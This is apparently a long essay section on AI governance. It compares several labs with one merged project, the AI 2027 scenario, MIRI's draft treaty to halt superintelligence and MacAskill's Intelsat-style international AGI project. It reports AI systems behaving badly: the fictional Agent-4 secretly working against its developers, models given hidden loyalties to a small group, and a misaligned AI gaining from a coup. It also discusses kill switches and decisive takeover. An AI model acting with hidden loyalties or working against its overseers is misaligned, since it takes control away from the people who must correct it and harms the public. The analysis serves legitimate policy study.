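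Davidson answered that one responsible lab might make the others safer. It could find a solution to alignment and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead to dangerous AI, or show that a careful company can still make money, which would leave other labs without an excuse. He thought that closing all but one of the top five labs at random would make such a breakthrough less likely. The commenter estimated that these three outcomes, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk. He also doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, since they had shared little safety research relevant to their products.

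An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of building an aligned AI and, as in the earlier calculation for five developers, the projects fail independently. With five projects, the chance that all succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Under the offence premise, a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, so having five projects instead of one lowers the chance of a good result from 40% to about 1%. If a single success is enough to protect everyone, having five projects raises that chance to about 92%.

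Davidson thinks the good-apple argument for keeping several labs is much stronger than the argument against at present and will be for a few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. This is a sensible compromise but an awkward policy, because it would mean keeping several labs now and merging or stopping them later, when they would be much richer, more powerful and harder to control. By 2025 he was more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably better than six too.

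The commenter also argued that regulation strong enough to solve the problem would amount to centralisation, because a single authority would decide who could train what. Davidson and Hadshar use "centralisation" only for a world where one project does all the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The distinction matters when applying Hobbes, whose sovereign had a monopoly on force but, in chapter XXI of *Leviathan*, left subjects free to buy, sell and choose their own trades. His argument supports a power strong enough to restrain every lab, but it does not show that this power should own the only lab.

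### A project that can only pretrain

One proposal in the discussion tried to get the safety benefits of a single project without giving it so much power. Only a "Pre-Training Project" could pretrain models and test them for catastrophic risks. The law would ban it from doing anything else, and outsiders would monitor it closely. More than five private companies would adapt its models, turn them into products and sell access to them. The project could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics, and no other Western lab could race it to train a bigger model.

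This would solve much of the access problem. It would do less to prevent a coup, because the project could adapt models for its own research, including AI agents that do AI research. The project would have the newest model before any of the companies, and agents that could improve it. Using them for anything else would be illegal, but the project would have the most capable AI available to help it avoid detection. The companies would also depend on the project for every new model, so they would be poorly placed to complain. According to the proposal, more work is needed to determine whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

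Commenters also asked why the project should be only Western. One author thought the case for combining American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, since no government can regulate a race between the two countries. But the same author expected most of the security benefits to disappear in a joint project, and the authors thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to one.

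### AI-enabled coups

In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed the worry about power in *AI-enabled coups*. Plotters need the help of people who might refuse orders, a restraint that Buterin valued, and the report describes three ways AI could remove it. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Somebody at a lab could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public but advance the interests of a small group. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

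A merger makes exclusive access to the most capable AI much more likely, because no other company would have a comparable model to sell. It probably also makes secret loyalties in AI models harder to find, because fewer independent experts would be looking for them, though Davidson and Hadshar note that fierce competition can give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch them. A merger matters less to the danger of a president replacing the army with machines, because he could also buy the machines from competing companies.

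A participant in the discussion of the report added that an attempted coup would help a misaligned AI. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal of power, and could not easily bring in other people to supervise those systems. Somebody who fears only misalignment therefore still has a reason to care who runs the project.

Supporters of merging could reply that there are legal ways to make coups harder, such as training AI systems to refuse to help with them. Those methods would also work in a single project as long as its leaders wanted them to, but competition gives other people a chance to find out if leaders don't want them to work.

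### The merger in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Scott Alexander and colleagues described a merger in detail in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to continue or slow down. The scenario has two endings, and the merger happens in the one where the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down.

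OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a safer system that is easier to understand but speeds up research only about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The company has given up its lead, and DeepCent is catching up. The president therefore uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The other companies agree in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

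In the story, the merger makes safety easier. OpenBrain can use weaker, safer models because it has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and hundreds of alignment researchers join the project. But the merger also makes China fear that the United States will build an insurmountable lead, and China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Davidson and Hadshar warned about this reaction.

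The new committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some of its members fantasise about taking over the world. To stop them from doing so, the whole committee must approve any change to the AI's goals, and every member can read the records of what the others ask it to do. These rules protect the members from each other but would not protect the public from an agreement among them, and the president also heads the branch of government that would have to enforce the law against them. In an interview with Lawfare, the authors explained that the committee ends up in control in this ending because its members choose the AI's goals.

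The scenario in *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is fiction, so alignment succeeding within months of the merger in the scenario is no evidence that it would in reality. *AI 2027* also states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

Their actual recommendation, published in July 2026, is nearly the opposite of a merger. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, with several companies in several countries moving slowly towards superintelligence around 2040. The labs would reveal nearly everything except the weights, so that outsiders could check their work. A summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists the broad spread of AI among companies and countries as one of the plan's four principles. Kokotajlo supports this even though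 he thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the current race continues, so a high estimate of that risk does not have to lead someone to support a merger. Unlike a merger, however, his plan needs an agreement with China.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, rejected central control more generally that month in *All Watched Over* (2026). He argues that governments have often used threats to justify taking away people's freedom, and that the loss can be too great even when the threat is real, as Soviet spying in the United States was during the McCarthy period. He concludes that no party, including an aligned AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. His examples are of dangers that a country could survive, and someone who accepts the offence premise would say that AI is different. Barak's answer is to measure the risks as they appear rather than aim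 for perfect safety.

### Government control without a merger

The government could also get much of what it wants through "soft nationalization", which leaves the companies separate. Officials would gradually gain influence over the labs without taking full ownership, adding measures as their worries about national security grew. They might, for example, place permanent staff inside a lab, require security clearances, approve large training runs in advance, take a seat on the board or buy a minority of the shares. Full public ownership would be a last resort, since it would be slow, expensive and legally difficult, and many officials would expect it to weaken the American lead.

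*AI 2027* describes its merger as a form of soft nationalization, which stretches the term. Soft nationalization usually means that several labs survive under a government that demands more and more of them. The merger closes five companies' projects and moves their chips to a sixth, which leaves a single AGI project regardless of who owns the shares.

Events in 2026 looked more like the gradual version. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early government access to them. Senior officials had also reportedly discussed taking stakes in the major AI companies, and Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI might give the government shares. Outright nationalization still had supporters, though some of them had little interest in beating China. *If the Markets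 Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into government agencies that provide AI as a public good, and running their research like that of the national laboratories.

Soft nationalization keeps the competitors that Davidson and Hadshar value and lets the state restrain all of them, but it can still concentrate power. A president with a representative in every lab, early access to every model and a veto over every large training run might control the industry without a merger. A merger would at least be a single, visible decision, and if it needed money from Congress, legislators could set conditions before it began. Gradual control might never give them that chance, because no single step would seem important enough.

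## 2025 to 2026: A worldwide halt enforced by states

A president with a veto over every large training run could veto all of them. Some writers want governments worldwide to jointly block these runs until superintelligence is safe to build.

A worldwide halt is Hobbesian even though nobody ends up owning the dangerous technology. Hobbes's sovereign mainly needed the power to make everyone keep the peace, and a halt similarly requires a central authority with the power to stop companies and governments that would rather go on. That authority would have only the ordinary tools of a state, so its misrule would be less frightening than misrule by the owner of a superintelligence.

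### Yudkowsky's TIME article

In March 2023, an open letter called for AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that this was too little. He expected a superhumanly intelligent AI, built under anything like current conditions, to kill everyone, and thought learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

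The article became notorious for its enforcement proposal. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. In notes he added over the next two days, he denied proposing nuclear strikes and explained that the members should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

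Those notes come close to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. Yudkowsky argued that every law ultimately rests on force, that an effective treaty may mean sanctions or war, and that its supporters should admit this. He distinguished lawful force from private violence, which separates the proposal from a pivotal act by a lab. The distinction is weaker when force is used against countries outside the treaty, which never agreed to the law. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a non-member would be extraordinary, but he thought a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily would be impossible.

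A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article, was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter saw this as naive utilitarianism, in which high enough stakes seem to justify almost anything.

### Plans for a ban

*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote, has three phases. In the first, Safety, countries immediately adopt laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second, Stability, adds international institutions so that neither rivalry between governments nor a rogue developer can undo the national rules. Only then does the third, Flourishing, begin. MAGIC's moratorium, by contrast, would have protected a laboratory that kept working on advanced AI.

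The order of the phases creates a problem Hobbes would have recognised. Countries that adopt the national rules hold back before anything can compel the others to do the same. This is safe if all the countries close to superintelligence start together, or if the international institutions are in place before a rival catches up.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and knowledge would lead to human extinction. This is an extreme form of the offence premise, since a single developer would be enough to cause extinction, even without intending harm. The argument also removes the reason to cheat on a halt, because a government that believed the book would expect to die with everyone else if it won the race.

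The following month, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement names no enforcer, so people who disagree about who should hold power can all sign it. However, it does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists or what would happen to a country that went ahead without one.

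### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team tried to fill these gaps in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which drafts a treaty of fifteen articles. Its argument needs a weaker premise than the book's, because the team thinks even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

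The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. It sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data and use only approved methods. Inspectors from both the United States and China must give written permission on site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
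- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The ban would start at a level of training compute below that of the leading models of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone could download. Regulators could allow exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

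Inspectors can do little to enforce limits on training unless they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limits and judged how hard each would be to find.

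| Number of H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Challenging |

Registration alone would do little to prevent violations at the largest data centres, where an operator could break the ban in an afternoon. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, the operator has to switch it off. A simpler safeguard is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

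To find hidden clusters, governments would use satellites, sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre, to check that nobody had converted them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. But new production is much easier to watch, because one company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

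The draft also restricts the design of better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Inspectors might interview researchers and track where they work. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring practical.

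### Who would hold the sword

Three groups would share the coercive power. A technical body would run the inspections but have no soldiers. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the body's director, set policy and amend the treaty. Other countries could make suggestions, which the Council could ignore. The power to use force would belong to each member separately, so any country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions".

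Except in an emergency, a country would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

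For most of the world, this arrangement is close to a Leviathan with two heads. Even a country that never joined could face an attack. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could face an attack if it started again.

The Council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or to rule that a state has broken the treaty, so either of its two members could block such action against itself. Under the draft, each power would run its own verification programme and receive everything the technical body learns, but each power's last resort against the other would still be sabotage or war. This resembles the MAIM standoff, except that the two sides would agree beforehand on what counts as a violation.

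Hobbes would not have called this arrangement a sovereign, because he argued in chapter XXIX of *Leviathan* that dividing sovereign power dissolves it, as the parts destroy each other. Still, the division is probably the draft's best protection against abuse, because neither government would submit to the other or gain a superintelligence to use against everyone else. It also makes enforcement weakest against the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

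### A ban in one country

The question of who enforces a ban is much simpler when the ban is national. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In his announcement, Sanders cited that summer's attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

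The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

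The ban is broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers would call that AGI. The bill also bans "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. That is a serious drafting problem, though Congress could fix it by setting a level of ability at which each trait becomes illegal.

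Inside the United States, the bill needs no new sovereign, because police and courts can already enforce a law against every American lab. It cannot bind anyone abroad, but it would direct the government to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Roll Call reports that some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory pause without a treaty. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

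A one-sided pause could still help negotiations. Yudkowsky argued that if a moratorium began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage, and that stopping first would be convincing evidence of this. But President Trump did not seem interested in sending that signal. In the week the bill came out, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Trump criticised a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

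### Surveillance and falling limits

To enforce a halt, governments would have to monitor data centres and track some researchers closely. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports of sensitive technology and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

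The draft is much less intrusive than the surveillance Bostrom imagined, and someone with an ordinary home computer would notice very little. But more efficient training would undermine its limits, as it would MAGIC's. One estimate the team cites is that the computation needed for the same result falls to a third each year, so training that takes 16 chips today would take less than one chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, delivered about two years' worth of efficiency gains at once.

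Yudkowsky's TIME article proposed lowering the ceiling on computing power for training as algorithms improved. MIRI's team wants to stop the research that would make lowering it necessary. These restrictions on research would keep surveillance mostly confined to data centres, though they may look like the most extreme part of the draft. They would also require some surveillance of research itself, which is easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice altogether. US courts might also object to the restrictions. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret even when a private citizen discovers it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech.

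The plan has become harder to carry out. In August 2025, MIRI's team thought existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training and worry less about how people used finished models. OpenAI's later figures suggest that its agents can now do some AI research unaided. If existing models can do prohibited research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, which the team had warned would be more invasive and might be impossible.

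### The risk of war

Yudkowsky argues that stating the threat of force clearly makes war less likely. If Russia thought the allies were bluffing, it might build a large computing cluster, and the allies might then bomb the cluster because they really believed it could kill everyone. He says the allies should announce their intentions even if the cluster is harmless, since the danger of war comes from each side misjudging what the other will do.

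This reasoning about deterrence is sound, but it also shows how a false alarm could start a war. Under MIRI's draft, an attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking country would judge that and the evidence for itself, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. The draft also assumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even though developers had already trained dozens of apparently harmless models on that scale.

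Yudkowsky cites Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a historical example. Scher and colleagues add the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could answer with nuclear weapons. These cases support enforcement against weaker states, but they are little help in predicting what would happen in the cases that matter most, such as an American strike on a data centre in China.

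### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of a halt often point to nuclear arms control, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that required each to give up thousands of warheads. They also exchanged data from their missile tests and allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

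However, an agreement on superintelligence would have to work much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most people consider that treaty a success, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, each such failure would risk extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that countries can adopt such rules, not that the rules will succeed.

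Aschenbrenner's objection to arms control also applies to a halt, since a secret project could be decisive when nobody else has a superintelligence. MIRI's team replies that the incentive to cheat is an illusion, because nobody can win a race to superintelligence. That may well be true, but the treaty would be stable only if governments believed it.

They would also have to keep believing it for a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban most intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. If a country left MIRI's agreement with its chips intact, it could resume training immediately. The team considered destroying all AI chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided the benefits of existing AI were worth the extra risk.

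### What a halt would cost, and who could end it

The draft would preserve today's AI and many specialised tools, but it would give up whatever more general systems could do. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay of about 13 years would lead to as many deaths as the expected deaths from a 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive. If the chance of extinction were 50%, the equivalent delay would be about 67 years.

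These figures favour building superintelligence because they treat it as ending all deaths at once, which no technology would do, and leave out people not yet born. They also depend on the delay removing the entire risk. Even so, on these figures, someone who puts the risk at 10% and cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably reject a halt lasting decades. Fewer people would die during a shorter delay, such as the slowdown over perhaps a decade that Kokotajlo's group described to Axios.

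Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They doubt that AI systems could solve it quickly, since early systems may be too weak to help and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. They also doubt that better defences would be enough. Even if computer networks eventually become very secure, AI might learn to attack them before then.

The draft has no expiry date. Possible conditions for lifting the ban include a long record of success in alignment research and strong protections against misuse, but the Council would make the final decision. Because the Council works by consensus, either China or the United States could keep the ban indefinitely. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits too early. The rule would also let a government behind in AI prevent its rival from ever using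 a lead. The inspectors might also be slow to declare superintelligence safe, because their jobs would depend on it remaining dangerous.

### If superintelligence could be made safe

Scher and colleagues think governments would want at least several years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers found a reliable way to make a superintelligence do what its owner wants. Their treaty would still apply in that case, because it defines superintelligence by what a system is capable of doing to humanity, regardless of how likely the system is to do it. A reader can accept this part of their case without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism.

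While everyone expects a superintelligence to kill its makers, both great powers have a reason to obey the treaty and punish violators. But the treaty would be much harder to enforce once they expected to control a superintelligence, because the leading country would be giving up a chance at dominance by obeying. In the earlier example with invented numbers, this is like raising the value of racing alone from 8 to 12, after which a country should race no matter how confident it is that its rival will hold back. The weaker country would still want the ban, but the leader might see little reason to stay in it.

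The case for a halt is stronger if only one side claims to have solved alignment. The other side could not easily tell whether the claim was true, and a government that wanted to resume the race would have a reason to make the claim even if it were false. A treaty could require both sides to test the method before anyone used it. Such testing would be valuable even to someone who thinks the risk is only a few per cent, provided it did not take decades.

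If both sides accepted the solution, they would still have to decide who could build the first system. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious development project under global monitoring as one condition for ending the halt. That would bring back the problem, which the MAGIC paper left unsolved, of how to stop the governments in charge from using the project's AI against everyone else.

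## January 2026: An international project designed to limit its own power

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, tried to design a project that could build superintelligence without letting any one government use it to rule the others. His proposal is the core of Forethought's seven-piece collection, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought describes most of the pieces as work in progress and does not plan to continue this line of research.

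*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended MAGIC as a way to put AGI under democratic oversight, but the MAGIC paper did not explain how MAGIC's members would vote. MacAskill gives exact voting shares and a draft treaty. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to check.

### The project and its alternatives

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill's main aims are at least a short monopoly on building AGI and a way to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. He compares a project led by democracies with three alternatives, and the table shows how he thinks the democratic project would differ from each.

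| | Compared with a US-only government project | Compared with regulated private companies | Compared with a UN-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Pooled resources might give a longer lead and more time to pause | A monopoly is more likely, so there is less racing | China is less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict |
| Legitimacy | Greater, and other countries are more likely to get a formal share of the benefits | Greater, because governments have a better claim to political power | Less |
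| Security | Harder, because more countries are involved | Better, because governments are more involved | Not compared |
| Bureaucracy | More, so the project might fall behind or mishandle dangerous AI | Less innovation | Less risk of deadlock in the Security Council |
| Abuse of power | Harder for one country to create a dictatorship | Easier, because power is more centralised | Fewer concessions to authoritarian countries |

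Allies could help an American project gain a lead by contributing money, researchers and chips, but waiting for them to agree on decisions could use up that lead. As a compromise, MacAskill proposes giving allies a say in a few important decisions and letting the United States make the rest.

He tentatively considers this the best feasible option. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he was confident only that a multilateral project would be better than a US-only one, and said he was more "agnostic and confused" about whether it would be better than regulated companies.

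### Members and votes

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become non-founding members by investing and accepting the rules.

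Votes would depend on how much of the project each country owns:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that obey the training limits and do not attack members, would share 10%. Half of this would be split equally between countries and half by population.
- The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares but would not get votes.

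Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five of the others to agree, and any four of them could block the decision.

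The draft treaty leaves out the founders' rule, which gives the allies much less protection. If no country had bought any of the 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed to make major decisions alone. It would fall below two-thirds once other countries bought slightly more than one percentage point of the shares. It is also unclear whether the 10% carries votes for countries that never join. If it does not, and no country has bought shares, the United States would have 78% of the votes.

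These may just be drafting mistakes, but they show how much the design depends on a rule that is easy to leave out.

### What others could build, and what they would get

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. It would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill acknowledges that the project would make AGI arrive sooner, but he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

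Outside the project, companies in member countries could train models with up to 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Above that, they would need the project's approval and inspections to verify that they were not making an AI able to automate much of AI research. In another piece in the series, MacAskill argues that governments should restrict the ability to automate AI research most tightly while encouraging helpful abilities, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Forethought notes that he is unsure whether this is technically possible. It is difficult because companies will want their models to be good at writing and testing software, which is a large part of AI research.

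Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy the most advanced chips. Non-members in good standing would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's models and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The shares would be very uneven. If every country were in good standing, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the equity without paying. If the eight smaller founders divided their shares equally, New Zealand would get almost 1.9%, though it would have to pay for its share. MacAskill admits that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only way to get any international control of AGI.

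### What Intelsat shows

MacAskill based the design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company meant to work with other countries on a global system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed a temporary agreement to own the system together.

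The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% together, so these decisions needed some European support. For matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

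Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT. Competitors later weakened Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

This is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share control of an important technology that it could build alone. It did so to win over developing countries during the Cold War, to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, and because it needed ground stations abroad. The history also shows that a small group of allies can set up such an organisation quickly if they leave the hardest questions for later.

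It is weaker evidence that the United States would give up control of AGI. The negotiators in 1964 all expected America's technological lead to shrink, so its allies could count on a better deal later. An AGI project might increase that lead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to make the same trade. The superpowers could also tolerate each other's satellites. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small and threatened nobody. Even one rival superintelligence could be dangerous.

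America's allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, because the United States depends on them for chips. They could use this leverage to bargain for a place in the project, but it would be much weaker once the United States had enough chips to build AGI or could make its own.

### How a project could become a world government

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains that the terms matter so much because whoever runs the first AGI project will decide what values and instructions its AI follows. If that AI quickly improves itself into a superintelligence, the project may gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could perhaps automate nearly the whole economy, build an army or disarm other countries without bloodshed. Whether it then gave power back to others would be its own choice. The project would have become a world government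 in practice, although nobody had set out to create one.

They call these abilities speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves and how much the project relies on outsiders. A company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment to get access to its AI.

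These threats would work less well against a coalition, which would be stronger, might control the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer potential enemies. So although adding members makes it harder for one government to misuse the project, it also makes the project harder for outsiders to resist.

MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition because they are most worried about a single dictator. In a simple model, they suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If turning the project into an autocracy required four such leaders, the chance that all four had those impulses would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

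Under the project's voting rules, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so their assumption still gives a 20% chance. A major decision under the founders' rule needs the United States and at least five of its eight partners, which lowers the chance to about 0.2%.

Both calculations assume that the leaders' impulses are independent. If there were a 5% chance that a war or a shared political movement would push every member government towards autocracy, the risk would be at least 5% no matter how many members the project had. In a comment on the note, Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. National elections might become contests over the project, and one movement could win several at once. He preferred a system that could survive many simultaneous failures.

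MacAskill and Hadshar also defend leaving most countries out. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. They add that going from one ruler to representing a hundred million people increases moral diversity far more than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That argument relies on proportional increases, but the second step would extend representation to more than seven billion people who would have to live with the project's decisions.

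### Would the restraints hold?

MacAskill suggests physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The draft treaty includes the division of computing power but not the kill switches or the encryption.

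The encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use. Ordinary chips need decrypted weights to run a model, so the United States would often have working copies on its own territory. It could send troops into a data centre, and its engineers could look for a way to disable the kill switch. MacAskill suspects the United States would not accept the switches. He offers a milder version in which each founder owns some chips and can destroy only those.

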